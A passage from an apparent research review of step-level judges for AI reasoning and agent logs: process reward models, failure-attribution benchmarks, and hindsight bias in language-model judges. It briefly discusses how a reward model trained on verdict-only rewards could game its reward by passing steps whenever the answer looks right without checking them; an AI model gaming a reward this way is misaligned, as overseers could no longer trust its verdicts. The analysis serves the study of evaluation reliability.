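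The forward PRM's later scores make the limited view an even less likely cause. It also gave 1.00 to step 4, which claims that doubling 2k − 1 and adding 1 gives 2k + 1, when the result is 4k − 1. It then gave 0.99 to the final step, with the entire solution as input. The backward PRM gave the same step 0.08 with only the problem and that step as input. The forward PRM had both of those and more, so its mistake came from how it processed the solution.

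A purely backward reading can't check whether a step follows from the steps before it, as another of the paper's examples shows. A circle's area divided by its circumference is 20, and the problem asks for the radius. Step 3 correctly writes πr²/(2πr) = 20. Step 4 simplifies this to r²/r = 20, losing the 2, and step 5 concludes that r is 20 instead of 40. The forward PRM gave step 4 a score of 0.01, but the backward PRM gave it 0.63, because step 5 follows from it and step 3 was out of view. BiPRM's mixed score was 0.18.

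### A judge that reads the whole trace

GPRM, from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, is closer to a judge with the full trace. For each step, it receives the problem, the earlier steps with the verdicts it gave them, the step itself and all the later steps. It then writes an analysis under four headings:

- whether the step is consistent with the earlier ones
- whether the later steps make reasonable use of it
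- whether it still serves the original problem
- whether its logic and calculations are correct

The analysis ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect, which joins the record that GPRM reads when it judges the next step.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that a judge needs the later steps because solvers take detours. An exploratory step can look like a mistake until later reasoning uses it, and they hold that the step's correctness depends partly on that use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* conflicts with this view because it defines any extension of an erroneous prefix as erroneous. If a detour turns out to be necessary, either it was valid all along, and a good prospective judge should have passed it, or it contained an error that the solver later repaired. In both cases, the later steps reveal the detour's usefulness rather than its correctness.

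GPRM's scores on PRMBench fit this reading. Song and colleagues built the test by having the language model GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and they also included redundant steps, which are correct but unnecessary. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compare GPRM with GenPRM, a larger PRM that also writes out its analysis but isn't given the later steps. Before reinforcement learning, GPRM led by 14.0 points on redundant steps (67.0 against 53.0), but by only 3.4 points on the group of categories that covers false and contradictory statements. Later steps should help most with redundancy, because whether a solution needs a step depends on what comes after it. The two PRMs differ in other ways too, so the pattern is only suggestive.

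In the first of GPRM's two training stages, a much larger teacher model inserted errors into 80,000 solutions and carried their effects into the later steps. The teacher then wrote the four-part analysis for GPRM to imitate. When the teacher's verdict disagreed with the known label, the researchers had it correct the analysis, so some of GPRM's training analyses were written to fit the label.

The second stage trained GPRM by reinforcement learning on about 20,000 difficult examples built from PRM800K, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label. PRM800K solutions stop at the first error, so the teacher wrote five continuations after each wrong step, and the researchers kept only those that ended in a wrong answer.

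### Taking the later steps away

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model after the first stage with parts of its input removed. The PRMBench score is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect steps. People score 83.8.

| Input | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| No later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| No earlier verdicts | 69.8 | 61.1 |
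| Neither | 66.2 | 57.0 |

Without the later steps, GPRM lost 16.0 points on ProcessBench but only 1.3 on PRMBench. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues conclude that later steps are critical for locating the first error. The contrast may be due as much to the scoring, because PRMBench marks every step separately, while ProcessBench counts an entire error-free solution as misjudged if even one step is wrongly flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, it will pass 87% of error-free seven-step solutions. If it wrongly flags 6%, it will pass only 65%.

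The two inputs, the later steps and the earlier verdicts, also interact. Adding the later steps raised the ProcessBench score by 4.1 points, from 57.0 to 61.1, for a model without the verdicts, and by 16.0 points for a model with them. Adding the verdicts raised the score by 11.2 points when the model also had the later steps, but lowered it slightly when it did not. There is no obvious reason why the verdicts should help only a model that also has the later steps.

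A simpler explanation is that GPRM had learned to work with a fixed set of inputs and did badly when one was missing. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues don't say that they retrained the model for each row. Their cost comparison calls the versions with and without later steps the "identical" model, which suggests that they only withheld the text of those steps. GPRM had learned to check whether later steps made reasonable use of each step, so without them it might have treated valid steps as unsupported. Removing other parts of the usual format also lowered the ProcessBench score, by 7.6 points for the check on whether a step serves the problem and by 9.4 for the check on the step's own logic.

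For the same reason, 56.3 is a poor estimate of what a prospective judge can achieve. GenPRM, a PRM that had learned to work from the prefix, scored 74.3 on ProcessBench without later steps. GPRM matched that score after its reinforcement learning with a smaller model (4 billion parameters to GenPRM's 7 billion), but GenPRM's result shows that a PRM can reach that level without the later steps.

### What the later steps cost

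Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also measured how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and how much time reading ahead takes. The first row gives the mean of the PRMBench and ProcessBench scores. The other two rows give average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Use | Extra tokens | Extra time | Score without later steps | Score with later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
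| Judging a finished solution | 9.6% | 42% | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| Best-of-8 | 15.9% | 21% | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Step-by-step search | 71.7% | 42% | 48.6 | 55.0 |

The first row reports that the later steps added 11 points, but the earlier table puts the gain at 8.7. In that table, the model without later steps scored 71.6 and 56.3, which average 64.0. The first row instead gives 61.6, the average of 66.2 and 57.0, which are the scores of the model without the later steps or the earlier verdicts. Either the comparison removed both inputs or someone copied the wrong figures.

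In finished solutions, the later steps already exist, so the reward model only has to read them. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues call this nearly free, which is fair for tokens but not for time. In Best-of-8, where the candidates are also complete, the benefit was small. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 48.0. GPRM did no better than that without the later steps, and two points better with them.

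During a search, the later steps must be generated before GPRM can use them. At every step, the solver generates eight complete solutions that share the steps chosen so far. GPRM judges the next step of each solution using the rest of that solution, and the search keeps a step that passes. The search then discards everything after that step and repeats from the new prefix. GPRM therefore judges each step using one sampled continuation rather than the steps that will actually follow, which is closer to a rollout than to hindsight about a finished trace.

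The 6.4-point gain in search is the largest practical benefit in the table, but the version with later steps used 71.7% more compute. The version without them could have used that extra compute to judge more candidates at each step, and nobody has reported how well it would have done. Completing the candidates is also possible only where trying something out has no consequences, which is rarely true for an agent acting in the world.

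### How the ending can give away the label

Even with retraining and equal budgets, a gain from later steps could have two explanations. The later steps may help the judge check the step being judged, for example by showing where the numbers become inconsistent. Or they may reveal the expected verdict, so the judge can give it without checking the step, which is label leakage.

GPRM's reinforcement-learning data create a risk of leakage. After a wrong step, the researchers kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer, so the data contain no examples of a wrong step leading to a right answer. GPRM was rewarded for the verdict alone, so it could increase its reward by passing every step whenever the answer looked right. It doesn't see the reference answer, so it would have to recognise a right answer by itself, but that is often easier than checking each step. This can't explain the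 16-point drop, however, because the model in that experiment had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

The later steps in the first-stage data could reveal the error in a different way, since a language model rewrote them to fit an error it had inserted. PRMBench, which Song and colleagues built by a similar method, contains an example. The problem asks for a product of cosines, and GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. The detour is described as unhelpful two steps from the end, and the last step reads, "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x." A judge who reads ahead therefore learns that there was a mistake before checking any of the steps.

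The labeling in the same example also mixes validity with usefulness. Step 9 states the sum formula correctly, but PRMBench labels it as wrong, apparently because the formula doesn't suit the problem. The first false calculation in the detour comes in step 12. On such items, a judge gets credit for recognizing that a true statement doesn't help solve the problem, which is much easier after reading the later steps.

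ProcessBench contains solutions that models wrote without anyone inserting errors, but their final answers also help predict which solutions contain errors. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and discarded the few wrong-answer solutions in which the annotators found no error. All 1,700 remaining solutions with wrong answers therefore contain an error, compared with 521 of the 1,700 with right answers. A judge who knew only whether each answer was right could correctly say whether a solution contained an error 85% of the time.

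Without the later steps, GPRM still named the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when it had them. This is the best argument that the later steps give GPRM more than the knowledge that the answer is wrong, since that knowledge doesn't identify the step that made it wrong. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to GPRM no longer mistaking detours for errors. If they are right, the effect should be weaker on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from ordinary chat and mathematics models that seldom backtrack. But some of the misplaced verdicts may again have occurred because GPRM was tested without an input it had been trained with.

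BiPRM is more directly exposed because its training labels come from outcomes. The last step's label is effectively whether the answer is right, and an earlier step's label is whether a continuation from that step could still reach the right answer. Reading backward from the answer could therefore help the model predict these labels well, even if it never learns to check a step.

### A test that would separate the two

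The easiest control uses existing data, the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer. Of these, 521 contain an error and 1,179 don't, so a judge can't use the correctness of the answer to tell which are flawed. If the later steps help a judge check the reasoning, they should improve its verdicts here as well. If they mainly reveal whether the answer is right, the gain should disappear, and the judge may even miss more errors than if it saw only the prefix. Neither the BiPRM nor the GPRM results separate these solutions from the rest.

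Another approach is to show the later steps but remove the final answer. In the 16 × 25 trace, step 3 would become "320 + 90 =", so the judge could see the 90 being used but not that the total is given as 400. Deleting the last line wouldn't always be enough, because solutions often reach the answer several steps before the end and then restate or check it. Deleting those passages too would lose some legitimate evidence.

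A more thorough design would keep the endings but make them uninformative. For every prefix, a model would sample continuations until at least one reached the right answer and at least one didn't. The researchers would then train and test the judge on equal numbers of each, so that right answers were equally common after valid and invalid steps. Some prefixes would drop out because no continuation recovers from a serious error or none fails after an easy step.

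The hardest cases would be continuations that recover by stating the error, as in "16 × 5 should be 80". Such a sentence reveals the label, but it is also a correct argument that the judge can verify, and real traces contain many like it. Researchers could report results with and without these continuations, since a judge that improves only when the solver states the error is of limited use on traces where the solver never identifies it.

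Whichever design researchers choose, they should train a separate judge for each kind of input and give all the judges the same amount of computation. They should also include a strong judge, because the benefit of seeing later steps should shrink as judges improve. A judge that can check every step from the prefix gains nothing from later steps when judging validity. Consistent with this, BiPRM's Best-of-N gains fell from 4.2 points with the 1-billion-parameter base model to 3.9 with the 1.5-billion one and 3.3 with the 7-billion one. But the three models come from different families, and all of them are weak judges compared with the language models that now check most reasoning.

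## Finding the step that made an agent fail

Developers who debug an AI agent usually start from a run they know failed. The log may contain dozens of steps by several cooperating agents, and the mistake can come long before anything looks wrong. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step that caused the failure and the agent that took it. Researchers have tested language models on this task by showing them the whole log or one step at a time, with or without the correct answer to the agent's task. The results provide evidence about how hindsight affects a judge's ability to find a mistake.

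*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place, *Demon Slayer*, and counted the one below it as part of the top ten. Step 19 then gave the answer as five films instead of six. The retrieval was fine and step 19 only passed on the count, so step 16 is the one to fix.

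### A target that depends on the outcome

Most of this research looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Whether a step is decisive therefore depends on what happens after it. If another agent had rechecked the ranking and answered six, the run would have had no decisive error, although step 16 would have been just as wrong. A judge who sees only the prefix can tell that a step is wrong, but not whether a later step corrects it.

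Some failures have no decisive error in this strict sense. If a run contains two unrelated mistakes and either is enough to make the answer wrong, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure. Annotators who only read a log must imagine how the run would have continued after a correction.

Experiments can replace some of the guesswork in finding the step that caused a failure. *AgenTracer* (2026) labels runs by replaying them with changes and by planting faults. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, producing 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an injected error only if it turns a success into a failure.

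### Reading everything or reading in order

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of them, and people designed the team in the other 58. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts about 29 model calls per log for the teams designed by people, compared with 10 for the others. The expert annotators were unsure about a substantial minority of the labels and settled those cases together.

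In the Who&When experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each log in two ways, both with and without the correct answer to the task. It either read the full log at once or received it step by step, deciding each time whether the latest step contained the error and stopping at the first one it flagged. Its scores on the 126 logs from algorithm-generated teams were as follows.

| What the judge had | Right agent | Exact step |
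|---|---|---|
| Full log and answer | 54% | 12.5% |
| Full log only | 51% | 13.5% |
| Step by step, with answer | 35% | 25.5% |
| Step by step, without answer | 26% | 15.3% |

The judge that read the full log was much better at naming the responsible agent, including on the longer logs. Reading in order usually found the exact step more often, but all the step scores were low. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing finds the right step in 11.9% of these logs, so the full-log judge barely beat chance.

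Only the bottom row describes a prospective judgment, because a judge given the correct answer has information the agents lacked. Without the answer, reading in order was less than two percentage points more accurate at finding the exact step, a difference of about two logs. Most of its advantage appeared only when the judge had the answer, which raised the accuracy of reading in order from 15.3% to 25.5%. The judge may have compared each intermediate result with the answer.

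The Who&When researchers concluded that the answer helped in every case, but their results contain two exceptions. With the answer, the full-log judge's step accuracy in the table was a point lower, and the step-by-step judge found the exact step in the longer logs 7.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% without it. Each difference amounts to little more than one log, so neither is evidence that the answer hurt accuracy.

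### Other reasons for the difference

The two ways of reading also differ in ways unrelated to hindsight. Stopping at the first flag suits a label defined as the earliest decisive error, but it makes the judge less reliable on long logs. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of harmless steps will reach step 5 in 66% of logs but step 20 in only 14%. That could account for much of the fall in the step-by-step judge's accuracy, from 25.5% on the shorter logs to 7.0% on the longer ones. It would also lower agent accuracy, because an early false alarm blames whichever agent acted at that step.

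The step-by-step judge also makes a separate model call for each step, while the full-log judge makes only one. A fairer comparison would let the full-log judge read the log several times and combine its verdicts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of repeated reading on other logs. Going from 3 readings to 10 slightly improved most models' rankings of the suspect steps.

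The Who&When researchers also tested a hybrid, in which the judge read the full log to name the agent and then went through only that agent's steps in order. It found the exact step more often than either method alone, but used the most computation. The gain may not carry over to weaker judges. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven small models a similar two-stage prompt. On the shorter logs, six named the agent more accurately than with either method alone, but only one improved at finding the step.

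### The same comparison with newer models

GPT-4o's scores are now out of date. Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the failing step. The best scores were 52.4% on the shorter logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on the longer ones (Claude Opus 4.8). Judging from the percentages, they tested on only 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones, so Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more of the longer logs than the newer Opus 5 did. On the longer logs, each of the five models found the step at least 25% of the time and small open models at most 10.7%, which is a larger advantage than the modest one the paper describes.

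Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two ways of reading, using three 2026 models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). The table shows the range across the three models on all 184 Who&When logs and on 300 text logs from *Who&When Pro*.

| Measure | Full log | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, right agent | 62.0–62.5% | 41.3–46.7% |
| Who&When, exact step | 14.7–17.9% | 22.3–27.2% |
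| Who&When, within one step | 46.2–46.7% | 41.3–41.8% |
| *Who&When Pro*, exact step | 68.3–71.7% | 66.0–71.7% |
| *Who&When Pro*, within one step | 79.3–83.3% | 74.7–78.3% |

On Who&When, the original pattern still holds under exact scoring, but judges that read the full log do better if a verdict one step away also counts. These judges were off by exactly one step in about 30% of the logs, roughly twice as often as they were exactly right. In some of these cases they may have miscounted, whereas a judge that receives one step at a time always knows which step it is looking at. In others, they may have blamed the message just before or after the mistake. Such a miss matters little to a developer who will read that part of the log anyway.

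On *Who&When Pro*, the two ways of reading score almost the same, and both score far higher. Its labels are more reliable because each run is known to have been succeeding until the error was injected. But an injected error may be easier to spot than a natural one, so the higher scores don't show that the models would diagnose ordinary failures equally well.

### The step at which failure becomes inevitable

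Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. It has a different target, the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation from that point fails. This is the first step where the chance of success, q_t, reaches zero.

The two targets can correspond to different steps. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it. Under the usual definition, the first agent is to blame, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed.

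Their target depends on how a run could have continued from a prefix, not on how it ended. But the annotators had to locate it by reading runs they knew had failed, so hindsight bias may have led them to place the point of no return too early. The three annotators agreed moderately well on the step before they discussed the doubtful cases (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this doesn't rule out a bias that all three shared.

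GPT-4o found the labelled step at these average rates across the three systems.

| Method | With answer | Without answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Judge that looks up steps as it needs them | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| The same judge, able to replay the run | 33.3% | 27.6% |

In TraceElephant, the judge identifies the exact failing step more accurately when it reads the full log than when it reads step by step, the reverse of the Who&When result with the same model. Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's longer runs overloaded the step-by-step judge. The number of model calls can't fully explain the reversal, because runs by one of the systems, Magentic-One, have about 29 calls in both benchmarks, and reading the full log was still more accurate for those runs in TraceElephant. However, TraceElephant also records everything each agent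 received before it acted, which makes every step longer.

This reversal may depend on the set-up. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on half of the Magentic-One logs without the answer. It found the step 13.0% of the time when reading in order and 5.8% when given the full log, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 15.4% and 23.1%, respectively. Across the three models and five sets of logs in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' study, reading in order did better in 11 of 15 comparisons. These results are too unstable to show that either way of reading is generally better at finding the exact step.

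Showing the judge the correct answer has a steadier effect. In TraceElephant, it improved both agent and step accuracy for every method on every system. (Software tasks have no single correct answer, so the judge saw the test results instead.) But the record of what each agent had received helped more. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the full-log judge's step accuracy fell from 28% to 18%, about twice the loss from removing the answer. This information predates the step, and a judge needs it to tell whether an agent misread good data or received bad data. Who&When's logs leave most of it out, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's failures impossible to attribute reliably.

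Replaying the run helped a little more. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps, corrected each one and checked whether the next three steps improved. Chen and colleagues did not continue the replays to the end of the task because they had found that many failures stem from the design of the whole system, so even a proper correction might not lead to success. This is a practical objection to any definition that assumes correcting one step would have saved the run.

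### Causes and symptoms

Later steps can mislead a judge as well as inform it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 led to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. The failed attempts look worse than the click that caused them, so a judge that picks the most suspicious step will choose one that comes too late. Chen and colleagues' results for Magentic-One fit this pattern. Their judge found the decisive step in 52% of the runs where it came in the last third, but only 8% of those where it came in the first third.

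Deng and colleagues' remedy is to trace how each step used earlier ones. Their system, DeFA, divides a long log into segments and reads each in full alongside summaries of the others. It lists suspect steps, links each suspect to its sources and effects, and then chooses among the suspects. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When logs, compared with 43.5% for the best rival method. When the researchers removed the links but kept the same suspects and the text of their steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%. This is good evidence that later steps help with diagnosis if the judge follows an error's consequences back to their source. The reward model GPRM similarly used later steps to locate errors in mathematics. DeFA still performs poorly on long logs, finding the exact step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

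### What a model registers as it reads

Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested whether models that name the wrong step still contain the information needed to name the right one. They ran seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on each log and recorded the internal state at the end of every step. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to pick out the failing step from these states.

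| Method, range across seven models | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11.1–23.8% | 3.6–17.9% |
| Probe | 36.5–47.6% | 17.9–28.6% |
| Grafting | 22.2–38.1% | 10.7–28.6% |

Grafting is a method for getting the model itself to give a better answer. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text it draws on, tend to focus on the failing step. Others strongly influence the answer the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and feeds the winning step into the second. For every model, grafting found the exact failing step more often than any of the prompts did.

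Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about which step failed that doesn't appear in their answers. But the probe was trained on labelled logs and the prompted models were not, so its advantage could also come from learning that errors tend to occur at certain points or come from certain kinds of agent. Failures in Magentic-One cluster in the early steps, for example, so position alone would be a useful clue. Training a second classifier on only each step's position and agent would show how much of the probe's score these clues explain.

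The probe's results also suggest that much of what a judge needs to find the failing step may be available as soon as the step is taken, although the study doesn't discuss this. Like a standard PRM, the probe scores each step from its prefix. It uses the rest of the log only to compare the scores and choose the highest. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it found the exact step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 11.1% when the same model read the full log and answered. It's less clear whether a probe could raise an alarm as soon as the step is taken, because it would have to decide without seeing the scores of later steps.

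### When experts name different steps

In and colleagues question whether a failure has a single responsible step. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts sometimes disagreed about what the agents should have tried. One might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code. Knowing that the run failed doesn't settle such disagreements about whether a step was sound, because the other approach might have failed too.

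In and colleagues argue that language models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. When they compared the models' rankings of suspect steps with experts' combined rankings, all the models did much better than chance. But the experts disagreed partly because they could mark any number of steps, which leads people to include doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one step and agreed more closely. Disputed labels probably lower scores on Who&When, but they can't explain why accuracy drops so sharply on long logs.

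### Why these tests leave out success

These benchmarks score judges only on logs of failed runs. The judge has to locate a mistake that is already known to exist, so the benchmarks can't measure how often it would flag a step in a run with no mistakes. If a judge finds the right step in half of all failed runs, and a developer applies it to 100 runs of which 20 failed, it will correctly identify 10 decisive errors. If it always picks a step, it will also pick one in each of the 80 successful runs, and its benchmark score doesn't show how many of those steps are actually mistakes.

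The benchmarks also cannot show whether success makes a judge lenient, because they exclude runs that contain a mistake and still succeed. *Who&When Pro* discards an injected error if the agents recover from it, and TraceElephant leaves out the 160 successful runs that its researchers collected along with the failures.

Zhao and colleagues treat finding the failing step and detecting whether a run failed as separate tasks, and their detection tests include successful runs. On 376 software-engineering runs, the best method gave a failed run a higher suspicion score than a successful one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 660 runs of tau-bench, another agent benchmark, the best figure was 66.5%. But these tests label runs only by their results, so a method gets full credit for giving a flawed but successful run a low suspicion score.

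## Whether language models are swayed by outcomes

Testing whether a success makes a judge more lenient requires holding a decision fixed, changing only its outcome, and comparing the verdicts. Psychologists did this with people, and a few studies have now done it with language models. The effects range from very large to undetectable, depending on the model and on what it is asked to produce.

### Legal judgments and everyday predictions

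*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated a study of legal responsibility by Kneer and Skoczeń. After reading about someone who took a risk, participants in the original study estimated the chance of harm. Once they had learned whether the harm occurred, they rated how likely it had been, how far the person could have expected it, whether the person was reckless or negligent, and how much blame and punishment the person deserved.

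The researchers ran the study 100 times on each of four models. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the outcome changed all six ratings, with standardised effect sizes from 1.43 to 5.97. The largest effect on any rating among people was 0.83. For Gemini Pro, the outcome changed only the two probability ratings, but that model gave just 28 usable responses.

These effect sizes exaggerate the difference between models and people because they are divided by the spread of answers, and 100 answers from one model vary less than answers from 100 people. The average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. With the models' spread, a human effect of 0.83 would be about 1.5, which is near the bottom of the models' range and far from the top.

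In a second version, each participant saw both endings before rating them. People's ratings were then much more similar for the two endings, except on blame and punishment. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence did not differ significantly between endings, and it put the chance of harm at 50% for both in all 99 valid runs. For Claude 2.1, the ending's effect on negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but its effect on blame ratings rose from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2, almost all the effects grew. So showing a judge both endings does not reliably correct the bias. The blame and punishment ratings are weaker evidence of bias than the others, because the law often punishes harm more severely than risk.

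Later studies examined probability rather than legal responsibility. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues (2024) tested models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, which they measured as a shift towards the true value. In medicine, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of clinical timelines with and without later data. According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the judgments shifted when the models had the complete timeline.

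The most direct test on current models comes from Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It uses 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate sessions, a model estimated the chance of an outcome in one of three ways:

- before learning what happened
- after learning what happened, with an instruction to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone
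- after learning what happened, with the same question about the past but no instruction to ignore the outcome

The second estimate was lower than the first in all four set-ups that Jhang tested for this: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. The lower statistical bound on the drop ranged from 0.3 points for Flash at low effort to 2.4 points for Flash at high effort. The second estimate would have been higher than the first if the models had behaved like Fischhoff's students, whose estimates stayed 9.2 points too high when he told them to ignore the ending.

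Leaving out the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 for Flash at high effort. Because the instructed estimates were below the foresight estimates, Flash's estimates remained below foresight without the instruction, and Sonnet's were at most about two points above it. For Flash at high effort, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one had a larger effect, raising the instructed estimate by 4.5 points relative to the foresight estimate.

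Jhang doesn't determine why the instructed estimates fell. The models may have overcorrected, or the different wording of the question may have lowered the estimates. Either way, these models show little of the hindsight bias that psychologists found in people, at least for short everyday stories. But the test measured only how likely an event seemed, so it can't show whether they would rate a decision more harshly because it failed.

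### Lessons written after bad luck

Nakayashiki studied a less direct way an outcome can affect a decision. Many agents write lessons after each run and read them before later runs. ReasoningBank, one method for doing this, gives the model different instructions for writing a lesson after a success than after a failure. If a good decision fails by chance, the lesson may advise against repeating it.

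The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. Each tool had a log of 180 to 365 past runs, with success rates of 80–93% for the better tool and 50–70% for the worse one. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

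The test then had three stages:

1. A script produced a previous run in which an agent chose the better or the worse tool, and the researcher assigned it a success or a temporary error.
2. A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it with ReasoningBank's instructions.
3. A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

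The saved note could be the lesson, the lesson written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or an order to use the worse tool with no reason given. Nakayashiki fixed and published the protocol before the main test, which produced 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a run that used the better one.

| Saved note | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
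|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 15.0% | 17.6% |

The failure alone hardly affected the next choice. Models shown the failure and an irrelevant note still chose the better tool 99.6% of the time. The lesson written from the failure had no effect when the previous run had succeeded. Only the two together made a difference. The lesson added no information about the tools, so it gave a model told where the lesson came from no reason to choose differently. However, the experiment did not include a note that only restated the failure, so some of the effect may come from reading about the same failure twice.

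Three of the lessons Nakayashiki prints suggest how this can happen. Each recommends switching to the other tool after an error during a run, but the later session applied that advice to its first choice in a new run, when no error had occurred. In such cases, the lesson may be reasonable and the later session may have misapplied it. Nakayashiki didn't measure how common this was.

In half of the tasks, the log also included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 in the others. Choosing the worse tool is clearly a mistake if failures are independent. Without the statement, that choice could be reasonable because the better tool might still be faulty, although the prompt described both tools as operational that day. But with an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, the models chose the worse tool after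 only 0.4% of failures overall, which means at most about 0.8% in the half without the statement. The lesson therefore seems to have prompted most of the switching in that half too.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that the other tool still looked better in the log. Another is that ReasoningBank's instruction after a failure is to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something needs to change. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

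### Differences between models and two remedies

The effect differed greatly between models. After a run with the better tool, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse one, whether they had the usual lesson or the irrelevant note. The effect was small for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1 points). The other six models account for most of the average effect.

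Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound using only what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows the share of runs in which the six most affected models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. With an irrelevant note, Qwen 3.8 Max was the only one of the six that ever chose the worse tool, in 4.3% of runs.

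| Model | Usual lesson | Lesson with added sentences | Lesson from single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both changes helped on average, and the single instruction helped more, but neither worked for Mistral Large 4. Unlike the usual instructions, the single instruction treats both outcomes alike and allows the writer to recommend no change, and either difference could explain its advantage. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so it's also unclear whether either approach would stop an agent from learning from a lasting tool failure.

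The harm doesn't depend simply on whether a lesson names the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons from failures, more than any other model, yet never acted on those lessons. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons from failures, but they still affected its choices. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the harm comes from writing bad lessons or from reading lessons badly. Having Opus and Qwen read each other's lessons would help separate the two.

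This experiment is relevant to soundness because it concerns whether one bad result should discredit a good choice. But it tested written lessons and later choices, and no model graded the earlier decision. So the 11.6% figure does not estimate how often a judge would mark down a sound step after a failure.

### Recall that isn't detection

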